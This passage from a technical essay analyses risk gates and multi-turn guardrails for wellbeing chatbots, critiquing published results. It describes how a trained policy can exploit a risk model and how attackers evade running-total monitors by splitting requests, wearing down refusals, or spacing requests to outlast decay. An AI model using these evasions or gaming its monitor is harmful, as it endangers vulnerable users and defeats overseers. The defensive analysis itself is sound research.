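3. Several value models, called critics, estimate the long-run reward of each action. The controller keeps the highest estimate, $Q^+(a)$, and the lowest, $Q^-(a)$.
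4. It mixes the two estimates according to the risk:

$$Q^{\text{gate}}(a) = (1-\hat\rho(a))\,Q^+(a) + \hat\rho(a)\,Q^-(a)$$

5. It removes every action whose risk is above the limit.
6. It takes the remaining action with the highest mixed value. If none remains, it takes the action with the lowest risk.
7. It records the reward minus a penalty proportional to the estimated risk, then updates the risk model and the critics.

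### One turn for the wellbeing chatbot

The same steps can choose a reply for the wellbeing chatbot. The figures are again illustrative and differ from those in the earlier example.

| Candidate action | Optimistic value | Pessimistic value | Risk | Mixed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a coping exercise | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Ask directly about safety | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Listen (null action) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
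| Offer crisis contacts | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

The mixed value of the exercise is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, the highest in the table. At a limit of 0.10, the filter removes the exercise and the chatbot asks about safety. At a limit of 0.01, no option passes the filter, so the chatbot falls back on crisis contacts, even though their risk is twice the limit.

Here the filter affects the choice more than the mixing does. Without the filter, the system would still choose the exercise unless its estimated risk rose above 0.35. For actions that pass a limit of 0.10, the optimistic estimate has at least 90% of the weight in the mixed value.

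Relying so heavily on the optimistic estimate is dangerous when data are scarce. The critics' estimates tend to differ most for rarely tried actions, so such an action can easily have one very high estimate. If its risk score is also too low, the formula gives that high estimate almost full weight. A more cautious designer would rank the actions that pass the gate by their pessimistic values. In the table, the direct question would still rank first, with 0.5.

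The fallback also has a weakness, because it relies on the same risk model that just rejected everything, and that model may have broken down.

### The glucose and navigation results

Liu, Chen and colleagues trained the controller on 10 virtual patients for a simulated month and tested it over the next 14 days, with a risk limit of 0.25. The table shows the share of time blood sugar was in the target range and the share it was dangerously low (below 70 mg/dL).

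| Controller | Adults: in range | Adults: too low | Adolescents: in range | Adolescents: too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-gated | 82.0% | 4.2% | 71.6% | 11.2% |
| PID (conventional feedback control) | 80.4% | 9.7% | 66.6% | 20.3% |
| PPO (standard reinforcement learning) | 77.3% | 2.2% | 65.7% | 13.8% |
| Safe-PPO (a safety-enhanced version) | 76.0% | 1.9% | 66.3% | 13.3% |
| Planning over hidden states | 74.4% | 11.6% | 56.9% | 10.0% |

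The risk-gated controller kept patients' blood sugar in range the longest in both groups. But adults using it spent about an hour a day with low blood sugar, the most dangerous state in the short term, compared with 27 minutes under Safe-PPO. Even PPO without a gate did better on this measure. The controller's lead over PID in adults, 1.6 percentage points, is also small compared with the variation between patients (a standard deviation of 12 to 19 points). Its clearest advantage is speed, since it made a decision in 4 milliseconds, while the planner took 62.

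In the comparison with recalculated risks described earlier, the predicted risk of the dose actually given exceeded the limit in 47.6% of steps. The algorithm allows such a dose only when no dose passes, so the fallback must have chosen nearly half of the doses. A wellbeing chatbot that fell back this often, with the values in the table above, would offer crisis contacts in about half of its turns.

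The controller cut the average cost from PPO's 110 to 37 in the first navigation task and from 278 to 106 in the second, leaving both costs above 25. It also halved the reward in the first task and cut it from 25 to 11 in the second.

Liu, Chen and colleagues did not test the algorithm in dialogue. They prove that the learned values stay close to those of an ideal controller with access to the full history, provided that the influence of old events fades exponentially. That assumption is reasonable for insulin but fits dialogue badly. If a user said forty turns ago that she keeps pills at home, her remark is still just as important, but a summary of the last eight turns would omit it. A short-horizon risk score also misses harm that builds up gradually. Accounting for such harm requires planning several turns ahead.

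### A penalty for missing a crisis

The closest experiment in dialogue uses a penalty. Zhong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions*, trained a policy in simulation for emotional-support conversations. It chooses among ten strategies: empathic validation, eight techniques for questioning distorted thinking, and crisis intervention, which DeepSAGE's policy lacks. Its input is the user's message and labels from human experts, including one for the level of risk, so it does not have to detect the crisis itself.

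Crisis intervention earns 4 points when the risk is high and loses 2 when there is none. Any other strategy loses 1 point when the risk is high. A technique that suits the distortion earns 1.8 points, plus 1.2 if the distortion is severe.

Zhong and colleagues prove that the probability of choosing the safety action approaches 1 as the penalty for missing a crisis grows without limit. The proof considers a policy that picks each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q/T}$, where $Q$ is the action's value and the temperature $T$ sets how random the choice is. A larger penalty lowers the value of every other action but leaves the safety action unchanged. If $\Delta_j$ is the safety action's lead over action $j$, then

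$$P(\text{safety action}) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{-\Delta_j/T}}$$

Every lead grows with the penalty, so the sum shrinks to zero. The proof assumes a finite number of actions, a fixed temperature, and bounded rewards apart from the penalty. The penalty must not affect the user's reactions or the reward for the safety action. There must also be a single safety action with a higher immediate reward than any alternative, even without the penalty. The proof covers only users already known to be at high risk, and it assumes the learned values are correct.

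The penalties used in training also fall far short of what the limit requires. With ten actions and a temperature of 1, the safety action would need a lead of about 9.1 over nine equally good alternatives to be chosen 99.9% of the time. Its average lead over the best alternative was 3.7. Zhong and colleagues describe the safety penalty as much larger than the other rewards, but it is only 1 point, less than the 1.8 for a suitable technique. If the parts of the reward have equal weight, a policy that misses the crisis but picks a suitable technique for a suicidal user with a severe distortion still earns 1.8 + 1.2 − 1 = 2 points, though crisis intervention earns more.

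Zhong and colleagues tested the trained policy on 938 samples labeled high-risk. Crisis intervention, the safety action, had the highest value in 90.8% of them, but the policy chose it in only 80.7%. Leftover exploration may explain most of the difference, because at the end of training the policy still picked an action at random 10% of the time. If the test kept this setting, the expected rate would be about 83%. A simple rule that allowed only crisis intervention for samples labeled high-risk would have prevented both the errors from random choice and those from valuing another action more highly.

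Zhong and colleagues offer the proof as motivation for the penalty, not as a guarantee. The penalty did affect what the system learned. They used the policy's choices to produce training replies for small language models, which also learned to predict the labels. The version based on Qwen3-8B missed or misjudged 31% of high-risk cases, compared with 64% when they removed the safety reward. That is a large improvement, but a system that gets nearly a third of high-risk cases wrong still needs a separate gate.

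*Frictive Policy Optimization for LLMs* has the same trade-off between reward and risk, with penalties for intervening and for risk. It states that asking a clarifying question is better than answering whenever the penalty for asking is smaller than the resulting fall in the risk penalty. This holds only if both actions receive the same task reward. Suppose the penalty for asking is 0.1 and asking lowers the risk penalty by 0.2, but answering immediately receives 0.3 more task reward. The condition favours asking, even though answering has a total reward 0.2 higher after penalties.

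### Regenerating until a check passes

A designer who cannot retrain a language model can check its replies and ask for new ones. *SafeCtrl-RL* (Orme, Yu and Tan, 2026) describes a loop in which a language model drafts a reply and another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rates its quality and safety from 0 to 1. If the ratings fall short of 0.9, a learned policy picks one of 11 ways to revise the system prompt (the drafting model's standing instructions), such as adding the full history of earlier attempts or a summary. The first model then drafts again, until a reply passes or the attempts run out.

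The policy's reward is $q^6 s^4$, where $q$ is quality and $s$ is safety. It drops to zero if a critical safety rating falls below a floor, such as 0.8. Above the floor, quality counts for more than safety. A reply with quality 0.95 and safety 0.90 earns 0.48, while one with those scores reversed earns 0.43.

The loop raised the average score of four small language models from 0.305 to 0.818 on prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. Most of this gain came from retrying, since the fixed strategy of always adding the full history reached 0.807. The learned choice mainly saved time, needing about 3.7 attempts compared with 4.5 to 5.2 for the fixed strategies. Users would still notice the delay. Orme and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

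Regeneration can also make an imperfect check less protective. Suppose 90% of a model's drafts in some situation are harmful, and the check catches 90% of the harmful drafts but wrongly rejects 10% of the safe ones. With one attempt and a safe fallback, the user receives a harmful reply 9% of the time. With up to five independent attempts before the fallback, that rises to 31%, because each new draft is another chance for a harmful reply to pass the check. If only 10% of drafts are harmful, the rate rises only from 1.0% to 1.2%. Regeneration therefore suits models that occasionally produce harmful drafts, but if a model keeps producing them, the system should use the fallback after one or two attempts.

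### Bandits with a limit for every round

A contextual bandit is a simpler learner that treats each decision separately. It receives a description of the situation, takes an action, and observes the reward and cost of that action only. In *Safety by Design*, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026) study a bandit that chooses how strongly to act, from 0 to 1, as with a drug dose. In a chatbot, the strength might be how firmly to urge a user to call a helpline. The learner uses optimistic estimates of reward, which lead it to try promising actions, but pessimistic estimates of cost.

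Limiting the expected cost is not enough for them, because the actual cost varies and a stronger action makes it vary more. They require the actual cost to stay within the limit $\tau$ with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ in every round. If $\bar c$ is the highest plausible average cost at full strength and $\kappa$ describes how much the cost varies, the learner may choose a strength $a$ only if

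$$g(a)\left(\bar c + \kappa\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\right) \le \tau$$

The known function $g$ converts strength into effect. For example, let $g(a) = a$, $\bar c = 0.5$, $\kappa = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\tau = 0.4$. The safety margin is about 0.3, and the highest permitted strength is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. A rule that limits only the expected cost would permit 0.8. At that strength, the actual cost would exceed the limit half the time if the true average were 0.5 and the variation symmetrical.

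In experiments, Dragazis and Pacchiano's learner exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds, whereas a learner that limited only the expected cost did so in 13% to 24%. They do not compare the two learners' rewards, so it is unclear how much reward the extra safety gives up. They prove that the total reward lost, relative to the best policy under the same safety rule, grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. After 100 times as many rounds, the average loss per round is therefore about a tenth as large.

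The guarantee depends on assumptions that a chatbot may not meet. The learner has to observe the cost after each action, which a chatbot often cannot do. The cost also has to follow a known type of formula with bounded variation. The most important assumption is that $g(0) = 0$, which means the learner can always do nothing at zero cost. A chatbot talking with a user in danger does not have that option. Dragazis and Pacchiano did not test the method in dialogue.

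### Why the winner is riskier than its score

Choosing the most valuable action that passes a filter favours actions whose risk the model has underestimated. Suppose the chatbot can suggest a breathing exercise with a true risk of 0.06, or a writing exercise about a painful memory with a true risk of 0.16. The writing exercise is more useful when it goes well. Each risk score is either half or one and a half times the true risk, with equal probability, so the scores are correct on average for both exercises.

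At a limit of 0.10, the breathing exercise always passes, with a score of 0.03 or 0.09. The writing exercise passes only when its score is 0.08, half its true risk, and the chatbot suggests it whenever it passes. The chatbot therefore suggests each exercise half the time. Its suggestions have an average score of 0.07 but an average true risk of 0.11, which is above the limit. Checking the model's average accuracy over all candidates would not reveal the problem, because the bias arises only among the exercises the chatbot suggests.

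Adding candidates to find a better reply makes the problem worse, because the risk model could underestimate the risk of each one. If a chatbot drafts ten replies that each have a true risk of 0.12, and the scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, there is an 82% chance that at least one will pass a limit of 0.10.

A second risk model can rescore the winning intervention before the chatbot uses it. If its errors are independent of the first model's and of the same size, it blocks half of the writing exercises that passed the first gate. The chatbot then suggests the breathing exercise instead, and the average true risk falls to 0.085. The gain would be smaller if both models had learned from the same labels. Zhong and colleagues apply a similar idea to value estimates, using one copy of their network to pick the best next action and another to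 score it.

A pessimistic risk bound also helps. Dragazis and Pacchiano's bound on cost holds for all actions at once with high probability, so it holds for whichever action the learner picks. A bound that is reliable only for each action separately may not be reliable for the action the learner picks. The ensemble bound described earlier has neither guarantee.

### When training exploits the risk model

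Selection bias occurs even if the policy never changes, but training can increase it because the policy learns which actions get low risk scores. Suppose a wellbeing chatbot earns a reward when users return and loses some of it when the risk model flags a reply. The model flags "you don't need anyone else" but not "I'm always here at this time of night". Replies like the second keep their full reward, so training makes them more common. The share of flagged replies falls while users grow more dependent. A filter can have the same effect, because only actions that pass it can earn a reward during training.

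The extent of this depends on whether real outcomes correct the risk model, as glucose readings do in Liu, Chen and colleagues' simulation. A chatbot rarely gets such corrections, and never for actions the gate blocks.

Orme and colleagues' test could not detect exploitation of the evaluator, because Gemini's scores determine when a reply passes, reward the policy and measure the final result. If the loop had learned to raise Gemini's scores without making replies any safer, the results would still have improved. Orme and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold only for this evaluator. Zhong and colleagues have a better safeguard. GPT-4o wrote their training replies and graded the finished systems, but three psychology experts also graded the systems. The experts rated the three finished models between 3.9 and 4.1 out of 5 for handling risk, close to GPT-4o's ratings.

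*Frictive Policy Optimization for LLMs* argues that a risk score made of several parts is harder to exploit. The score combines misplaced confidence, contradiction, hazard and shifts in the system's estimate of what the user wants, and it rewards gains in information. A policy that avoided contradictions by writing vague text would lose points for providing little information. The argument is plausible but unproven. A warm, empty reply to a suicidal user could score well on everything except information. The argument also requires that the score seldom rank a riskier reply as safer among the replies the policy prefers after training, which are the most likely to benefit from such mistakes.

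Designers can limit how far training moves a policy from its starting point. *Frictive Policy Optimization for LLMs* proposes a limit that depends on the estimated risk. Zhong and colleagues penalise movement away from the starting point, and when they removed this penalty, the share of missed or misjudged high-risk cases rose from 31% to 36%. Such limits slow a policy's exploitation of errors in the gate's risk model but do not reveal it. To detect it, an operator can keep the risk model out of training and have people label a random sample of the replies that passed the gate. If the rate of harm in that sample keeps rising while the risk scores stay low, the policy has probably learned to exploit the model's errors.

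## Gating risk that builds up over many turns

A gate that judges one turn at a time can pass every turn of a conversation that ends in harm. Sometimes small risks add up. If each reply carries an independent 2% risk of harm, every reply passes a limit of 10%, but the chance of at least one harm in 30 turns is $1 - 0.98^{30}$, or about 45%. A risk budget for the whole conversation can limit this total. The problem is harder when one turn changes the effect of the next, because no single turn then causes the harm by itself.

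Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this buildup of risk Conversational Risk Accumulation. They define it as occurring when a conversation is harmful as a whole and no turn reaches the limit when scored alone, but a score that uses the history does reach its limit. In their account, a user can cause this by splitting a forbidden request into innocent questions, wearing down the model's refusals by rephrasing, or collecting harmless facts that together identify a person. The purpose of the conversation can also shift in small steps, and misleading instructions early on can affect later replies.

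A wellbeing or companion chatbot can harm a user without anyone intending it. For example, a lonely user who receives fifty warm replies may have less reason to call a friend, even though each reply is kind.

Designers can keep a running total of risk, so that earlier turns count towards the current decision, or plan ahead by estimating where the current reply may lead.

### A running total: HRGuard

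*HRGuard* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) uses a running total to stop assistants from helping a user manipulate someone else. In one test dialogue, the user has met a lonely person through online dating and wants to send messages that will keep that person thinking about them. The user then asks for steady contact even if the other person slows down, and in the fourth turn requests a timed sequence of messages to send after each missed reply. The early requests could come from someone shy, but the fourth asks for a schedule for pressuring a lonely person. Without a gate, a small Llama model wrote the sequence.

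At each turn, a language model checks for a list of features, and HRGuard adds up their weights to get the turn's score $r_t$. Asking for money under cover of affection adds 5, isolating the person from friends adds 3, and emotional manipulation adds 2. Protective advice subtracts 1 and a safe refusal subtracts 4. The running total is

$$c_t = \max(0,\; 0.85\,c_{t-1} + r_t)$$

The gate fires when the total reaches 6. Four turns that each score 2 give totals of 2, 3.7, 5.15 and 6.37, so the gate fires on the fourth turn, although no single turn looks serious. With a steady score $r$, the total climbs towards $r/0.15$. A steady score of 0.9 therefore never fires the gate, because the total approaches 6 without reaching it.

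HRGuard also fires when a single turn scores at least 5, or when the features match a fixed pattern. In the dating example, HRGuard stopped the conversation because the features matched the pattern of scheduled messages combined with emotional manipulation. Once HRGuard fires, the user gets a standard refusal and the assistant answers no further turns.

### How well HRGuard worked

Tan and colleagues wrote 1,000 five-turn dialogues, half with an attacker who wants help with manipulation and half with a possible victim who wants advice. They ran the dialogues on eight language models and tried the gate in two positions. One version scores the user's requests before the model replies, and the other scores the finished reply. GPT-4o-mini supplied the features for the gate and also judged the final dialogues.

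| Protection | Attacker dialogues with harmful help |
|---|---|
| None | 78.9% |
| General safety instruction | 52.9% |
| Gate on requests | 13.0% |
| Gate on replies | 10.1% |
| Both gates | None observed |

With both gates, the judge found no harmful help in 4,000 attacker dialogues. Tan and colleagues calculate an upper limit of about 0.075% for the true rate, but the 4,000 dialogues are 500 scenarios repeated on eight models, so they contain less independent evidence than the calculation assumes.

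Each gate, used alone, failed on one model, and the averages don't show this. The gate on requests lowered the rate of harmful help on Llama-3.1-8B only from 74.0% to 72.6%, while the other seven models ended between 0% and 8%. The gate on replies left the rate at about 79% on Qwen2.5-14B and below 1% on the others. In both failures the share of refusals also barely changed, and since the gate refuses whenever it fires, it apparently hardly ever fired. Tan and colleagues suspect the transcripts or the scoring pipeline in the second case, but they do not identify the fault. An operator who checked only the average would miss a gate that does almost nothing on the model in use.

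The main test also gave the gate a label identifying each user as an attacker or a victim, which no operator has. Victims bypassed the gate, so it could not block them by mistake. Tan and colleagues later report results for two models without the labels. The gate on replies caught as many attackers as before, but it blocked 7.6% of victims' dialogues on one model and 5.2% on the other. A blocked victim who asked how to recognise pressure would read that the assistant cannot help plan manipulation.

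Those rates sound low because half of the test users were attackers. If 100 of 10,000 people asking for relationship advice were attackers, and the gate caught all of them and wrongly blocked 5.2% of everyone else, only about 16% of its blocks would be right. The test contained no ordinary users with ordinary relationship problems, so the gate might wrongly block more or less than 5.2% of them.

Most of the dialogues also did not need a running total. The median score of an attacker's turn was about 13 to 15, more than twice either threshold, and the gate on replies typically fired by the second turn. The gate fired equally often with only the single-turn score, only the total, or the full rule, and changing the factor from 0.85 to 0.70 or 1 made no difference either. The experiment is good evidence that a judge with a list of manipulation tactics can catch requests that general guard models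 miss. On the four models in that comparison, harmful help remained in 23% to 30% of all dialogues with Llama Guard and in at most 5% with HRGuard. But the experiment hardly tests slow build-up, which would require attackers whose individual turns score 1 or 2.

The measured effect also depends on the judge. With DeepSeek-v4-flash as judge, harmful help across all dialogues fell from 34.8% to 1.3% with the gate on replies, and with Qwen2.5-7B from 8.9% to 0.9%. With a small Llama model as judge, the rate rose from 50% to 70%, apparently because that model often labelled refusals as harmful help. Two human annotators agreed with each other on harmful help in 89% of 160 cases, but they and GPT-4o-mini seldom marked the same case as harmful.

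### What the total should forget

The factor 0.85 halves the weight of a turn's score in a little over four turns. Without this decay, a steady score of 0.9 would fire the gate on the seventh turn, but a steady 0.1, which might be only noise, would fire it on the sixtieth. Some decay is needed so that long, harmless conversations can continue.

Forgetting also lets a patient attacker avoid the gate. Suppose a user repeats a request that scores 4, with small talk that scores 0 in between. If the request comes every six turns, the gate fires on the third request. If it comes every seven turns, the total never rises above 5.9 and the gate never fires. Negative scores are a larger weakness. After three turns of score 2, the total is 5.15. If the assistant then refuses a request and the turn has no other feature, the total for the gate on replies drops to 0.37, even though the user has just asked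 for something bad enough to refuse. It would be safer to score a refusal as 0 than to let it cancel earlier risk.

A fixed window, like the seven days in Kim's journaling app, discards past events more abruptly, since each event counts fully until it drops out. By contrast, *ParetoMIL*, a method for early risk detection in dialogue, computes a risk that never falls during a conversation. That suits a lasting danger, such as an attacker who has already obtained half of a forbidden recipe. But an erroneous increase also becomes permanent. If each harmless turn has an independent 0.5% chance of pushing the risk over the threshold, 39% of harmless 100-turn conversations will be flagged.

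Mishra and colleagues' framework records what the assistant has disclosed about each person. In long conversations, it can let old disclosures fade while keeping the riskiest people on record. They also recommend that the gate clear a warning only after a sustained period of low risk (hysteresis) and treat repeated scores just below the threshold as a risk in themselves.

For the wellbeing chatbot, this suggests two kinds of memory. A bad mood on Monday should count for less by Friday, so a decaying total suits it. The chatbot should store lasting facts, such as the pills at home in the earlier example, separately and without decay until the user says something that changes them. The designer also has to decide whether to carry the total over when she opens a new chat. Resetting it to zero discards the estimate even though her situation has not changed, but keeping it means storing sensitive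 inferences about her.

### Planning ahead: Shielded Trajectory Sampling

Picano and Niyato estimate what could follow from each reply, whereas a running total reacts to what has already happened. Their companion chatbot keeps a probability for each of five stages of attachment. The user begins by treating the chatbot as a tool (stage 0), then attributes thoughts and feelings to it (stage 1), adapts her behaviour to its social role (stage 2), becomes emotionally attached in daily life (stage 3), and finally replaces human relationships with it (stage 4). In their simulation, only stage 4 counts as harm.

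Planning is useful because a user at stage 2 is still two stages from stage 4. If the relationship moves up by at most one stage per turn, a gate that checks only the next turn assigns zero risk to every reply, whereas a gate that checks two turns can detect the risk. In a hypothetical example, a warm reply that encourages companionship has a 0.30 chance of moving her up a stage. The chatbot can then redirect her to friends and family, which leaves only a 0.05 chance of moving up again. The risk of reaching stage 4 is 0.30 × 0.05, or 0.015, so the warm reply passes a gate with a risk limit of 0.05.

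With a different user, redirection might work less well and leave a 0.20 chance of moving up. The warm reply would then have a risk of 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 and fail, while redirecting twice would have a risk of 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 and pass. If the chatbot can't tell which kind of user it is talking to, the warm reply has to pass for both, so the gate blocks it.

Picano and Niyato apply this idea to plans of up to seven replies, followed by protective replies up to the eighth turn. A plan passes if

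$$\min_{\theta}\; P_\theta\bigl(\text{stage 4 not reached within 8 turns} \mid b^\theta,\ \text{plan}\bigr) \ge 1-\delta$$

Each $\theta$ is a candidate model of how the user reacts, $b^\theta$ is the belief about her current stage under that model, and $\delta$ is the highest acceptable risk. Because of the minimum, a plan passes only if it passes under the least favourable model. A reply is admissible if at least one passing plan starts with it.

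The system chooses from five types of reply, ranging from reinforcing companionship to redirecting the user towards other people, so there are 78,125 possible seven-turn plans. It avoids checking them all by filling the rest of each unfinished plan with the most protective reply. If even that version fails, no other way of finishing the plan can pass. Each passing plan has a weight, which is higher if the plan is useful and likely to stay safe. The system chooses the admissible reply whose passing plans have the greatest combined weight. This favours replies that leave many good options open over those that depend on one ideal continuation. A neural network estimates the weights in advance, and its choices matched those of the exact calculation in 91% to 100% of cases.

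### The simulated results

Picano and Niyato ran each policy through 600 simulated conversations of 30 turns. When the chatbot always gave the most immediately useful reply, which in this simulation means reinforcing companionship, 99.8% of users reached stage 4. With the planner, using $\delta = 0.05$ and plans of two turns, 2.7% did, the same share as with a filter that used only the latest message. With a running risk score based on the work of Mishra and colleagues, 5.3% reached stage 4. The planner, the filter and the risk score were about equally helpful.

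Planning helped when redirection was less effective. The table compares the planner with a filter that uses the conversation history but checks only the next turn.

| Turns planned | Effect of redirection | Harm with planner | Harm with memory filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Strong | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| 2 | Weak | 2.7% | 17.8% |
| 7 | Strong | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 7 | Weak | 0.2% | 9.0% |

In every row, the two policies differ in helpfulness by at most 0.005 on a scale up to 1. The filter doesn't plan, so its results presumably vary with the number of turns because Picano and Niyato adjusted its threshold to match the planner. The pattern makes sense because a chatbot that can easily reverse growing attachment can wait until the danger is close, but one that can't has to act while the next turn still looks harmless.

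### What the guarantee assumes

The 5% limit applies to only the next eight turns of the conversation, and the system recalculates it at every turn. The limit requires only that a safe continuation exists. The system doesn't have to follow it, and may choose a different reply at the next turn that uses up the safety margin. One simulated policy always chose the most useful reply that passed the check for two-turn plans. It harmed 6.3% of users over 30 turns with a 5% limit, and 31.7% with a 20% limit. No reply passed in 5% of the planner's turns and 21% of the other policy's, so the system had no guarantee on those turns.

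The shortcut for unfinished plans is valid under two assumptions. First, a user at a higher stage must be at least as likely as one at a lower stage to end the next turn above any given stage. Second, one type of reply must be the most protective for every user model at every stage. The second assumption is doubtful for real people. Redirecting a user to her friends may help at stage 1, but at stage 3 she may have no friends left to call and may take the suggestion as a rejection.

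The guarantee also requires one of the candidate models to describe the real user. Picano and Niyato use three models for each type of user, with parameters within 25% of a central estimate. They took some of those estimates from studies of real conversations, including the finding that a reinforcing reply makes escalation 7.4 times as likely as a neutral one. They chose the baseline chance of escalation, 6% per neutral reply, themselves because they found no published figure. If the real chance were 12%, all three models could be wrong in the same direction.

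Even in the simulation, the planner's most probable stage was wrong in 44% of turns. The low rate of harm shows that a system can act sensibly on an uncertain belief, at least when its models of users are right. A language model wrote the messages used to learn the cues, since no public dataset labels messages with these stages. Picano and Niyato tested cue detection on 177 real messages, but nobody has yet followed real users to see whether they move through the stages as the models predict.

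### Early warnings and accurate warnings

Both remedies require a decision about when the evidence is strong enough to act. Waiting provides more evidence, but the user may be harmed or leave in the meantime. *ParetoMIL* separates the estimate of risk from the decision to warn. It learns from labels for whole dialogues, not individual turns. An operator can adjust a single parameter to trade accuracy for earlier warnings without retraining the system.

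Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, use the same kind of control and measure how late the evidence arrives. They had three language models rate the turns of failed conversations and software-agent runs from five datasets. Only 4.7% to 11.3% of turns were highly relevant to the failure, and the first of these came on average 59% to 84% of the way through. The failures included unsolved support requests and unsuccessful attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity, not harm to users. If signs of danger in counselling appear as late, a gate that must warn in the first few turns will often have too little evidence to do so reliably.

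Their detector combines two estimates. One predicts the outcome from the conversation so far and rises early, but its peak accuracy is lower. The other looks for the few most informative turns and rises later. For customer support, combining them raised the best accuracy from 69.5% to 81.3%. The detector also cost less than a thousandth as much per decision as calling GPT-5.2 at every turn, which matters for a gate that runs throughout a conversation. With both gates on, HRGuard may need ten judgments for five turns.

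Training can push a detector too far towards early warnings. *TRACER* (2026), a method for predicting failure in task-oriented dialogue, gives correct warnings an extra reward that is larger when more of the dialogue remains, while false early warnings incur only the ordinary training penalty. In *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization*, An, Ryu and colleagues find that online grooming detectors trained on labels for whole chats flag grooming before there is enough evidence, because such a label applies to the greeting as much as to the request for secrecy. The researchers therefore train theirs on signs of entrapment in individual turns.

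In the earlier threshold example, reaching a user who needs help does 19 units of good, and a needless check-in does 1 unit of harm. Suppose 50 of 10,000 users need help. At turn 3, a detector might find 30 of them and raise 199 false alarms, for a net gain of 371 units. At turn 8, it might find 45 and raise 100 false alarms. Waiting is then better only if the users are still in the conversation and helping one at turn 8 still does more than about 10.5 units of good.

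### Tiered responses

With a ladder like Kim's, a system can respond mildly to early, weak evidence and keep drastic measures for later. Mishra and colleagues recommend four steps once the running score passes its threshold. The system first warns the user and asks what they are trying to do. It then adds friction, such as asking for confirmation or restricting the documents it can search. Next it switches to a more cautious model or stricter instructions, and if the risk persists, it ends the session and saves a record for review. Ending the session suits a company assistant that someone is trying to trick into revealing data. In a wellbeing chatbot, it would cut the user off when risk is highest, so the final step there should bring in a person.

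The score behind these steps combines three measures. The first is how far the topic has moved from the conversation's original purpose. The second is how much the assistant has disclosed about each person, and nearly complete profiles count disproportionately. If a profile has six items, disclosing two gives a factor of (2/6)², or 0.11, and disclosing five gives 0.69. The third is whether the assistant's refusals are becoming less frequent. The default weights are 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20 respectively, and the suggested threshold for a warning is 0.45.

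To illustrate the score, Mishra and colleagues constructed three 30-turn conversations as sequences of numbers, with no real text. The score stayed below 0.09 for harmless browsing and rose to 0.51 for a forbidden request split into fragments. They designed the numbers to show these patterns, so the gap between the scores is not evidence that the method detects risk. In the third example, a user gradually wore down the assistant's refusals, but the score peaked at 0.17, too low to produce a warning at the default threshold.

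The simple weighted score did much worse in tests with labelled conversations. Mishra and colleagues generated 1,200 eight-turn conversations from templates and paired the harmful ones with harmless ones on the same topics. On the 240 conversations held back for testing, the score had an AUROC of 0.598, where 0.5 is chance. A threshold meant to catch 90% of harmful conversations flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones. The score was worst at detecting the gradual collection of personal facts, because the harmless versions were about Marie Curie and Alan Turing and contained more names than the harmful ones.

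The test is stronger because these conversations are all the same length. In CoSafe, an older dataset that Mishra and colleagues also examined, every gradual attack has three user turns and every comparison conversation has one. Counting turns separates them perfectly, so a running total could score very well on that dataset just because it grows as a conversation gets longer.

A small neural network trained on the same measures and a few others reached an AUROC of 0.993, but this fell to 0.829 after a language model reworded the templates. A version trained to ignore the type of threat still reached 0.919. Neither version reliably detected new types of threat. When Mishra and colleagues trained the second version on four types and tested it on a fifth, its AUROC ranged from 0.26 for requests split into fragments to 1.00 for attempts to wear down refusals.

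The threshold was even less stable than the ranking. With five types of threat in the training data, the second version flagged every ordinary conversation in a sample at a threshold of 0.476 and none at 0.492. Mishra and colleagues report that it caught 90% of harmful test conversations at the lower threshold and all of them at the higher one. Both figures cannot be true of the same conversations, because raising the threshold cannot increase the number flagged.

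They also tested the networks on 750 attack dialogues written by people and 222 ordinary conversations of the same length. The first network still ranked the conversations well, with an AUROC of 0.919. But at the threshold chosen on synthetic conversations, it caught only 20.7% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 1.8% of the ordinary conversations. An operator who used that threshold in a live system would miss about four out of five attacks.

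## Setting the threshold on data with a statistical guarantee

A threshold chosen on labelled cases from the chatbot's own use is less likely to fail the way Mishra and colleagues' threshold did. Unlike a cost-based threshold, it also doesn't require putting numbers on benefit and harm. The simplest method is to try many thresholds and keep the one with the best results.

### Searching for the best threshold

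Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026), in *When to ASK*, searched for a threshold in this way for a navigation task rather than dialogue. Their system guides a figure across a grid of ice with holes. A trained policy proposes each step, and if its uncertainty is above the threshold, a language model receives the proposal and chooses the step. To measure uncertainty, the system runs the policy 100 times with random parts of its network switched off, then measures how much the outputs vary and how uncertain each one is.

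The best threshold within the allowed range of 0.10 to 1.20 depended on the language model. For models with 3 to 14 billion parameters it was above 0.9, which kept their unreliable advice out of most steps. For models with 1.5 and 72 billion parameters it was below 0.55, and on one map size it was 0.12 for the 72-billion model. An operator who replaced the language model but kept the old threshold could therefore get a gate that fires far too often or hardly ever.

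The search did not improve the system much on familiar map sizes. On the largest maps, the policy alone scored 0.79, and no language model improved on that. The best results came from smaller maps that the policy had not trained on, where it scored almost zero alone and up to 0.95 with a large language model. But the system consulted the language model at every step in those tests, so they support combining the two models but don't show that the threshold picks the right moments to consult the language model.

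Searching for a threshold also makes the chosen one look safer than it is. Suppose a designer tries 20 gate settings on 100 labelled conversations. Each setting would harm 3% of users, and the settings' results are independent. Any one setting has a 5% chance of showing no harm in the sample, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 62%. If one does, the designer keeps it and reports a harm rate of zero. The same selection effect makes a winning intervention riskier than its score suggests. The effect is weaker when the settings are neighbouring thresholds on a single score, because these allow mostly the same actions. The designer could measure the real rate on fresh test cases, but would still need a way to choose the threshold.

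### Conformal risk control

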